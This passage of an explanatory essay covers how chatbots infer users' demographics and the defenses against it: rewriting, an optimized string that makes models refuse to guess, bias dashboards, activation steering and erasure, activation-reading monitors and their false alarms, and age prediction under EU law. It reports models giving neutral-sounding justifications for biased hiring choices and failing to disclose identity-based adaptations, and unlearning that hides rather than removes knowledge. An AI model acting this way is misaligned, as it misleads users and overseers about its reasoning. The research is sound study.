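Rewriting a message requires no access to the model, but the writer has to know which words to change. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 Americans could recognize what a text reveals about its writer. Each participant read four short invented comments, each revealing one of eight traits, such as age, occupation or place of birth. For each comment, participants rated how likely a language model was to infer each trait. They recognized the revealed trait 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location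 (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), and frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

The researchers then named the trait and asked participants to hide it without changing the comment's meaning. Only 28% of these rewrites stopped a language model from inferring the trait, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One comment, supposedly by a taxi driver, mentioned that "folks respected me driving them around more". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still revealed the job. ChatGPT hid the job by changing it to interacting with people.

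To compare strategies, the team analyzed 124 rewrites. Most participants reworded the text, which worked in 37% of cases. Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67%, and making the text vaguer worked in 71%. The absolute rates are too high because the team tried to include as many successes as failures, and the 71% figure comes from only about 14 rewrites. People might try harder with their own messages than with a stranger's comment, but they would first have to notice what the message reveals, and the participants were poor at that.

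In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for revealing words. One language model guesses the trait and explains its reasoning step by step. The system also records which words a Llama model relies on most just before it guesses. Another model uses both kinds of information to rewrite the text, and the process repeats. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, its own accuracy at guessing traits from invented comments fell from 71% to 27%. The table shows how often Llama-2-Chat 13B guessed individual traits correctly.

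| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |

The rewriting may have hidden gender nearly as well as location, even though the result for gender looks like a failure. A model with no evidence would guess gender correctly about half the time if women and men were equally common, but it would almost never name the right city. The rewriting failed more clearly for income, where accuracy barely fell.

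The same team also tried leaving the text unchanged and adding a string of characters that makes a model refuse to guess. Their program makes random changes to the string and keeps those that make the reply more likely to begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Adding the string reduced accuracy to below 7% on four open models. But the string only makes a model refuse requests to guess, and the cues remain in the text. A chatbot that adapts its salary advice to a user's apparent gender does so without being asked to guess, so it has no such request to refuse.

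Some cues are also part of the question. The parent in the invented message at the start could correct "explain me how works", but couldn't ask about Child Benefit without revealing a connection to Britain.

### Showing users the guess

The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built sits beside the chat window and lists the user's apparent age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. All four start as "unknown" and update during the conversation. Users can pin a trait, for example by setting gender to "male", and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. The display uses the reading probes, and pinning a trait steers the model along the control probes' directions.

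The 19 volunteers asked for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. The dashboard became more accurate as they talked. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With eight men and 11 women, that gap could be due to chance.

Many participants used the controls to see what other people would be told, and nearly half of the participants found some bias this way. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to "male". Another participant, a woman, also found the answers better with that setting and said she was sad that the setting didn't match her own profile.

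The man with the Maldives trip also got suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had inferred that he was a woman. The display was wrong about him but matched the answer he got, and users need that match to understand a strange suggestion. The display isn't always this informative, since a probe may reflect what the user wrote rather than what the model assumed. A single before-and-after comparison is also weak evidence of bias, because almost any change to a model's activations can alter an answer, and steering one trait often affects others.

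Participants liked the dashboard and rated their wish to see the chatbot's guesses about them at 6.1 out of 7, though five found seeing them uncomfortable. Ten said they trusted the chatbot more when its guesses were right. This is a risk, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly can still be wrong about their medication.

### Editing the guess in the activations

A user without a dashboard can still correct a chatbot by stating a trait, but the correction may not last. In a 2025 study of stereotypes by Neplenbroek and colleagues, simulated users stated their identity and then asked about foods, hobbies and other topics associated with a different group, such as a man asking about clothing design. For white and non-binary users, the probe on Gemma 2 9B indicated the stereotyped group more often (56% to 74% of conversations) than the stated one (24% to 39%). Llama 3.1 8B was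 less affected, but its probe still indicated the wrong gender in up to 39% of conversations.

The team then steered the models toward the stated identity. Afterwards, the most probable completion of a line such as "I think the gender of this user is" was the stated group in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. This measure favors the method because the probes had learned their directions from the end of that same line, so steering may mainly have made the group's name more likely. Steering also led the models to mention the stated group more often in ordinary answers, but when it was too strong, the answer was only the group's name.

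When users had not stated their demographics, the team steered the model toward "no information". This mostly failed, and sometimes the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned "no information" from greetings without personal details, so its direction may represent that the user hasn't stated anything, rather than a neutral view of the user.

Another approach is to subtract the guess. Yan, Wu and Le averaged the difference in activations between conversations with and without demographic cues, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction *v*. While the model wrote its answer, they changed its activations *x* as follows:

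new activations = x − α × (v · x) × v

In the earlier example with two numbers per token, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and a text with activations (3, 1) scored 2.6. With α = 1, the new activations are (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), which score 0.

On Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction reduced the share of recommended movies associated with the cued race by up to 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But the 13-point reduction required α = 5, which pushes the activations far past neutral instead of just removing the cue. It would turn the score of 2.6 into −10.4. Even then, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.8 points. Telling Mistral 7B to ignore demographics sometimes moved its recommendations closer to the stereotype.

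The method was also imprecise. In 18 tests on conversations with cues to two traits, it significantly reduced recommendations linked to the targeted trait in only seven. Recommendations linked to the other trait stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. All of these tests used movie recommendations and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The best evidence for editing activations comes from hiring, where the model judges an applicant instead of its user. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in cues to race or gender. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate prevented bias. When the prompt also described a real company's culture or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black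 and female applicants. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed the same bias, and gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning.

In the open models, Karvonen and Marks set every applicant's score along the race and gender directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If men averaged 2 on the gender direction and women 6, everyone would get 4. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only cue was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. The directions came from invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés. The method lowered one model family's results on a general knowledge test, with Gemma 3 models losing between 1 and 3.7 points.

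### Why an erased trait can return

Fair decisions don't prove that a trait is gone from the activations. Yan, Wu and Le didn't test whether a probe could still recover the user's demographics after their edit. Research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a trait completely, suggests that a probe often could.

Removing directions from a model's activations only defeats linear probes. Suppose that women's texts have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and men's have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each pair equally common within its group. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe learns to predict a 50% chance of each gender for every text. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every woman's text and −1 for every man's, so a probe that can multiply identifies gender perfectly.

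In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used earlier erasure methods to remove gender from representations of short biographies, and race from representations of tweets, in BERT, an older language model. Even after the best of these methods, nonlinear classifiers predicted the trait 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the same answer. The team's own method reduced their accuracy to about the level of that constant guess, but it also removed some information about people's professions. That loss was small for a newer model, DeepSeek 7B, when the researchers supplied the professions as information to preserve.

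A model can also recover an erased trait from other facts that correlate with it. If most users who mention nursing are women, "nurse" is evidence of gender. Erasing all such evidence would mean erasing the user's job, which the model may need for a question about night shifts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that complete erasure can preserve all other information, but the proof assumes that the trait is statistically independent of that information. When the two overlap, no method can fully erase the trait and fully preserve the rest, although a small overlap caused only a small loss in the paper's simulations.

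Erasing a trait is even harder in a chatbot. These erasure methods edit one list of numbers that summarizes a finished text, while a chatbot has activations for every token in every layer. Later layers can still draw on the user's earlier words, so the model could infer the trait again after it is erased.

### What an alarm would need

A monitor leaves the guess in place and alerts someone when the guess seems to be causing harm. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic wants monitors that read activations because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team says that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. These monitors are meant to catch misaligned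 behavior that a model doesn't verbalize, which may or may not involve a guess about the user.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such tools can reveal a user's apparent gender or occupation. An alarm would also have to distinguish guesses from defaults and ignore harmless guesses. The models that Holmov and colleagues studied, for example, seem to treat a user as male by default, in the absence of other evidence. A harmless guess might be that someone asking about Child Benefit lives in Britain. A guess matters only if it changes the answer in a way the user would object to. A developer could check this by editing the guess, generating a second answer and comparing the two. That would roughly double the computation for each answer checked, and an imprecise edit could introduce differences unrelated to the guess.

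False alarms are another problem. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 exploits an inferred trait, and a monitor catches 90% of these replies but also flags 1% of the others. In a million replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 exploitative ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The monitor could still help choose which conversations get a closer look. But a false alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for tools that turn activations into text, given that most of the claims Lek and colleagues checked in open models' explanations had no support in the text.

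### Training a model to keep its guesses to itself

Chatbots seldom tell users what they have guessed about their demographics, probably because developers have trained them not to. When users had not stated their identity, the models Neplenbroek and colleagues tested named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to questions like "What is my race?" But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

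A model that doesn't mention its guess about a user may still be making it, because training rewards the reply and not the process behind it. The model can earn the reward by suppressing the words in its final layers, as Llama-2-Chat seemed to do when its middle layers favored the right gender and its final layers replaced it. A similar problem affects "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested models trained to unlearn facts useful for cyberattacks and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The analogy is loose, since a model stores facts permanently but forms a new estimate of the user in each conversation. Still, training that only discourages a model from mentioning a trait puts even less pressure on the model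 to stop inferring it than unlearning puts on a model to forget.

A model can also make matters worse for the user by not stating its guess. If it changes its advice without writing something like "I've assumed you're a woman," the user has no chance to object. Asking the chatbot may not help. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research by Kantharuban and colleagues in which models didn't disclose that they had adapted their answers to the user's identity.

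Developers can instead train models to give equally good answers to users who differ only in an irrelevant trait. OpenAI's study of names suggests this is possible, since reinforcement learning made harmful gender stereotypes in answers much rarer. But training that equalizes answers for one cue may not do so for others, such as dialect.

### When guessing is the point

Some guesses are worth making deliberately, because a chatbot that ignores every sign that a user is 12 years old will treat the child as an adult. Yan, Wu and Le warn that removing information about age from a model's activations could remove useful protection for children along with the stereotypes.

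ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, is a large-scale example. It estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how the person uses it. If the system predicts that the user is a minor, or if the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Adults can remove these limits by verifying their age with a selfie through an outside company, Persona.

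OpenAI's age prediction is easier to defend than a hidden estimate in the activations. The guess has a stated purpose and known consequences, users can challenge it, and OpenAI can measure how often it is wrong. But it will wrongly flag many adults. Suppose that 5% of accounts belong to minors, and that the system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 45 minors and about 48 adults, so more than half of the flagged users would be adults. Those adults would have to accept the limits or give a company a picture of their face. That may be justified to protect children from serious harm, but it would be hard to justify for a guess that only adjusted the tone of an answer.

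Age prediction also doesn't control what the chat model itself infers. ChatGPT could apply adult settings to an account and still oversimplify a medical answer because the user's writing seems young.

OpenAI launched age prediction later in the European Union, citing regional requirements. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an inference about an identifiable person can be personal data. Companies may not process data that reveals traits such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. This extra protection does not cover age or gender.

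The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company meant to obtain it. A chatbot's mistaken guess that a user is gay could therefore be sensitive data. The law is less clear about an estimate that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply. A dashboard that displays the user's apparent ethnicity, or a monitor that logs it, turns that estimate into an explicit record, so a company might need the user's consent even if it uses these tools to keep such guesses in check.
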